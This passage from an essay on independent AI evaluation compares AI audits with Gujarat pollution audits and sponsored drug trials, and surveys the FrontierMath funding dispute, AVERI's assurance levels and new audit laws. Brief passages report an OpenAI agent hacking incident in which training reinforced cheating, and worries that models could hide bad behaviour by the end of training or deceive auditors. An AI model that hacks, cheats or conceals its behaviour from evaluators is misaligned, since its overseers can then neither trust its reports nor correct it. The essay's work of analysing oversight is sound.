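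Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI didn't agree until it was about to announce its o3 model that December. Epoch then named its sponsor without explaining who owned the problems or could read them. Many contributing mathematicians didn't know that an AI company was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that much.

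The arrangement drew complaints on the forum LessWrong. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. One reader urged Epoch to get that in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse. Even a written promise not to train on the problems would not have stopped OpenAI from using the test to choose between versions of a model.

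In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the figure was accurate. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the figure until it had tested o3 on held-out problems, which Epoch was still preparing.

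When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The gap between this result and OpenAI's score is too large to be due to chance. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power, and noted that the two tests used different sets of problems (180 in OpenAI's and 290 in its own). The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products. OpenAI had said in December that its high score required a very large amount of computing power.

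None of these explanations involves cheating, and a released model that had memorised the solutions would probably have scored well above 10%. But the early score was a poor predictor of the performance customers would get.

Epoch's main remedy was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This would expose wholesale memorisation but could miss a smaller advantage. If a model solved 25% of the other 250 problems, it would have to score below about 12% on these 50 for the difference to be statistically significant. OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems.

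Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. It also accepted a further commission from OpenAI for harder problems. Disclosure takes almost no effort, and Our World in Data now mentions OpenAI's funding alongside the scores it republishes. Disclosure alerts readers to a possible advantage but doesn't remove it.

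### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. The written safeguards required auditors to hold a certificate and renew it every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify anyone who filed false reports.

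These safeguards didn't work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors apparently reported measurements they hadn't taken.

In a two-year trial with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules. Under these rules, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

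Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules and didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants made all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time, but it seldom did so for small violations.

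The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. They can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced most of them together. They also followed the plants for only two years, and warn that auditors and the people rechecking them might eventually collude.

The trial suggests that certificates and the threat of decertification may achieve little while a company can hire whichever auditor it likes. This main lesson probably applies to AI, but evaluating AI differs from auditing pollution in Gujarat in at least three ways. Two reviewers can honestly disagree about whether the risk of a catastrophe is "low," which is harder to check than a chimney's emissions, which a second engineer can measure in the same units. AI also has only a handful of experienced evaluators to assign, compared with dozens of certified audit firms in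 Gujarat. And truthful reports reduced pollution because a regulator was ready to punish the worst offenders, while most AI evaluations so far have had no such consequences.

### Industry-sponsored drug trials

Medicine has much more evidence about companies that pay for research on their own products. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

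The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of quality, and they did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. If sponsorship does cause bias, it probably does so through choices that these checks don't cover. A company can compare its drug with a poorly chosen dose of a rival's drug, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Similarly, an AI developer can run a competitor's model in a weak harness or withhold a bad score, and a checklist of good testing practice could miss both.

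The review can't show how much of the difference is bias, because nobody assigned sponsors to drugs at random. Companies may mostly fund trials of drugs that already look promising. A drug company also often helps design the trial of its own product, which makes these trials more like first-party evaluations or commissioned safety reviews than like FrontierMath, where OpenAI paid for a test that Epoch runs on every company's models.

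### Choosing and paying the evaluator

If someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator, the developer can't pick a lenient one. The evaluator also has less reason to soften a report to get hired again. The drawback is lost expertise, because a newly assigned evaluator has to learn how a complicated company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where that learning is expensive.

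Payment from a common fund removes a related pressure, but someone has to set the fee and collect it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that philanthropy and AI companies currently fund most assessments. It discusses payment by insurers, regulators or business customers, or through an industry levy, but recommends none of them because there is so little evidence. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk.

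Brundage and colleagues also want to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15% of yearly fees. That limit would be hard to meet in AI, since an auditor paid equally by five leading developers and no one else would get 20% of its fees from each. It could meet the limit by also working for smaller companies.

The paper came from AVERI, the auditing nonprofit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. AVERI's own funding shows how hard it is to avoid all ties to AI companies. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. For large-scale audits,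 Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select."

### Access and publication

An evaluator whose income doesn't depend on favourable reports may still fear losing access. A legal right to access would reduce that fear and make it harder for a developer to steer reviewers towards its safest model or most flattering documents.

A developer might also give evaluators a different version of a model from the one it releases, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works, so that evaluators could check whether the public is getting the version they tested. They also say that evaluators need versions without safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities.

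They describe the conflict between the two sides in terms of sets. P is the information that one side wants to keep private, and R is the information it requires from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, they have a mutual privacy problem if:

P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the developer each need something that the other wants to hide. An evaluator may need to inspect a model's internal activity, which could help a thief copy the model. The developer may want to monitor the evaluator, which could expose secret test questions. Google's double-blind pilot dealt with a simpler case, in which the evaluators only had to run their questions.

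A developer can also limit an evaluation by negotiating its scope. MINT Research describes METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and the company Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed events from about 1,300 transcripts. But the agreed scope excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, even though OpenAI's analysis found that a training run had reinforced complex cheating. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training data, unfinished versions of models and developers' responses to warning signs, because bad behavior might appear during training and be hidden by the end.

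An evaluator's right to publish keeps a developer from suppressing unwelcome results or, as with FrontierMath, delaying disclosure of its own involvement. But unlimited publication could expose trade secrets or help someone build a weapon, and a developer that fears publication may share less with the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board, and sometimes regulators, receive the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has certified as fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions, but readers would still have to trust the auditor's judgment.

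### Checking the evaluator

Gujarat's repeat measurements gave auditors a reason to do the work properly. In an AI equivalent, a second team would repeat part of an evaluation with the same access as the first. That team could check test results and factual claims, such as whether a company had followed its own release procedure, more easily than overall judgments of risk.

Rechecking would cost far more here than in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a basic audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. If a full repeat cost the same and a regulator repeated one audit in five, rechecking would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per audit. That is small compared with a leading developer's budget, but the repeats would take up scarce experts' time.

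They propose permanent supervision by a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would accredit AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. They would also require lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

### AVERI's four assurance levels

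Saying that a company was audited means little unless readers know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length and access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Gaps between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
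| AAL-2 | Months; some model internals, training logs and staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, training data and decisions | Very sophisticated deception or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

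The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to the paper, only AAL-1 was achievable immediately in January 2026, AAL-2 was expected to follow by about the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be feasible in 2027 if investment began soon. METR's later work inside Anthropic had some features of AAL-2 but a narrower scope.

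AVERI wants auditors to examine whole companies because a sound finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. A company might have a safe public chatbot and a riskier internal model, or change its software after the audit. Its customer-facing service might be secure while its stored model weights are easy to steal.

The scheme's weakness is that its strictest independence rules apply only at the higher levels. It requires payment from someone other than the developer only from AAL-3 upward, although the Gujarat evidence suggests that letting the audited firm choose and pay its auditor can spoil even a routine audit. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a newsletter article, objects that AVERI doesn't settle who will do the audits or on what terms. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and other organisations that might get more work if companies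 adopted its proposals. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it is a reason to want outside scrutiny of them.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Researchers who test a model without a contract may have to break the developer's terms of service to find a flaw, and the company could then close their accounts or sue them. Paid auditors may also fear lawsuits if an honest report lowers a company's share price.

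Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor," or legal protection for good-faith testing. It would apply only to people who disclosed flaws responsibly, didn't misuse sensitive data and followed other published rules. It should cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits. But broad protection could leave nobody liable when an auditor carelessly approves a dangerous system. Even without a law, developers could promise in their terms of service not to retaliate, as many companies already do for people who report security flaws.

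### Laws and codes in December 2026

Most existing rules require developers to disclose outside evaluations, but few require the evaluations themselves.

| Rule | Outside evaluation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers report how far outside evaluators took part; no compulsory audit | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No compulsory audit after amendment | Enacted |
| Illinois's AI safety act | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Enacted in July 2026 |
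| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent evaluation, if the company can find qualified evaluators | Voluntary |
| US FRONTIER Act | Independent audits of large developers, as introduced in July 2026 | Pending |

New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the requirement disappeared during months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence.

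Illinois became the first state to require audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. It bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans any payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

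But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules, and the act doesn't provide for random rechecks. The auditor assesses whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework, so a company could pass by following a weak framework.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. State officials may therefore be unable to tell whether the developer has removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

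The penalties are modest too. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, those are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. Large developers may care more about bad publicity than about the fines.

The EU's code also goes beyond self-reporting. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that sign it must undergo independent evaluations, including after a model's release. In return, regulators presume that they comply with the AI Act. There is an exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. This is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it could also give companies an excuse not to search thoroughly. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

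The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require audits. In a statement of support published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Gujarat had a competitive market, and plants used it to buy cheap, favourable reports. Competition would help only if verifiers lost business for being wrong and couldn't gain it by being lenient.

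Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a revised version of the FRONTIER Act and two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by December 4.

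### Objections to compulsory evaluation

Skeptics doubt that there are enough qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on the safety of leading AI systems. If lawmakers demand more audits than these people can do well, companies may get superficial ones. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, reply that delay would let poor practices become entrenched, and suggest starting with the most advanced models and riskiest uses.

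The staffing needs seem manageable if the law covers only a few companies. If five companies each needed an assessment on the scale of METR's assessment of Anthropic, the work would occupy 12 or 13 people for eleven weeks. A full audit would need more people and a wider range of skills, but Illinois has allowed until 2028 to train them.

Deep access creates a security risk, since a spy could bribe or hack each additional person who can reach a model's weights. To reduce that risk, evaluators can work on the company's premises, use monitored computers or run tests in a secure enclave. Companies already share valuable secrets with financial auditors under similar restrictions. The Illinois law lets a developer limit note-taking and copying, which protects its secrets but makes the auditor's work harder to check later.

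Companies also worry about delay, especially if their rivals don't have to wait. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, examining releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leaving fast-changing software to automatic monitoring. Apollo says that reviews of training could happen during training without delaying a release. Illinois's yearly audit won't block releases either, but a developer may have replaced its main model several times before the report appears. A rushed test just before release can be nearly useless, as Apollo found with Claude Opus 4.6.

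Government evaluators would not need to please paying clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be set up faster than a new private evaluation industry and be more independent. But it warns that a federal testing requirement would be only as strong as the testing agency's capacity.

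A government may also go easy on a company it regards as a national asset, or punish one that has opposed it politically. Brundage and colleagues propose giving several governments the power to appoint and remove members of the body that supervises auditors, and reserving many of its seats for people from outside the AI and auditing industries. This would make it harder for any one government or industry to control the body, though rival governments could take years to agree on its members. Relying on officials alone can also fail, as it did in Gujarat, where the High Court created the private audit system because government inspections had not controlled pollution.
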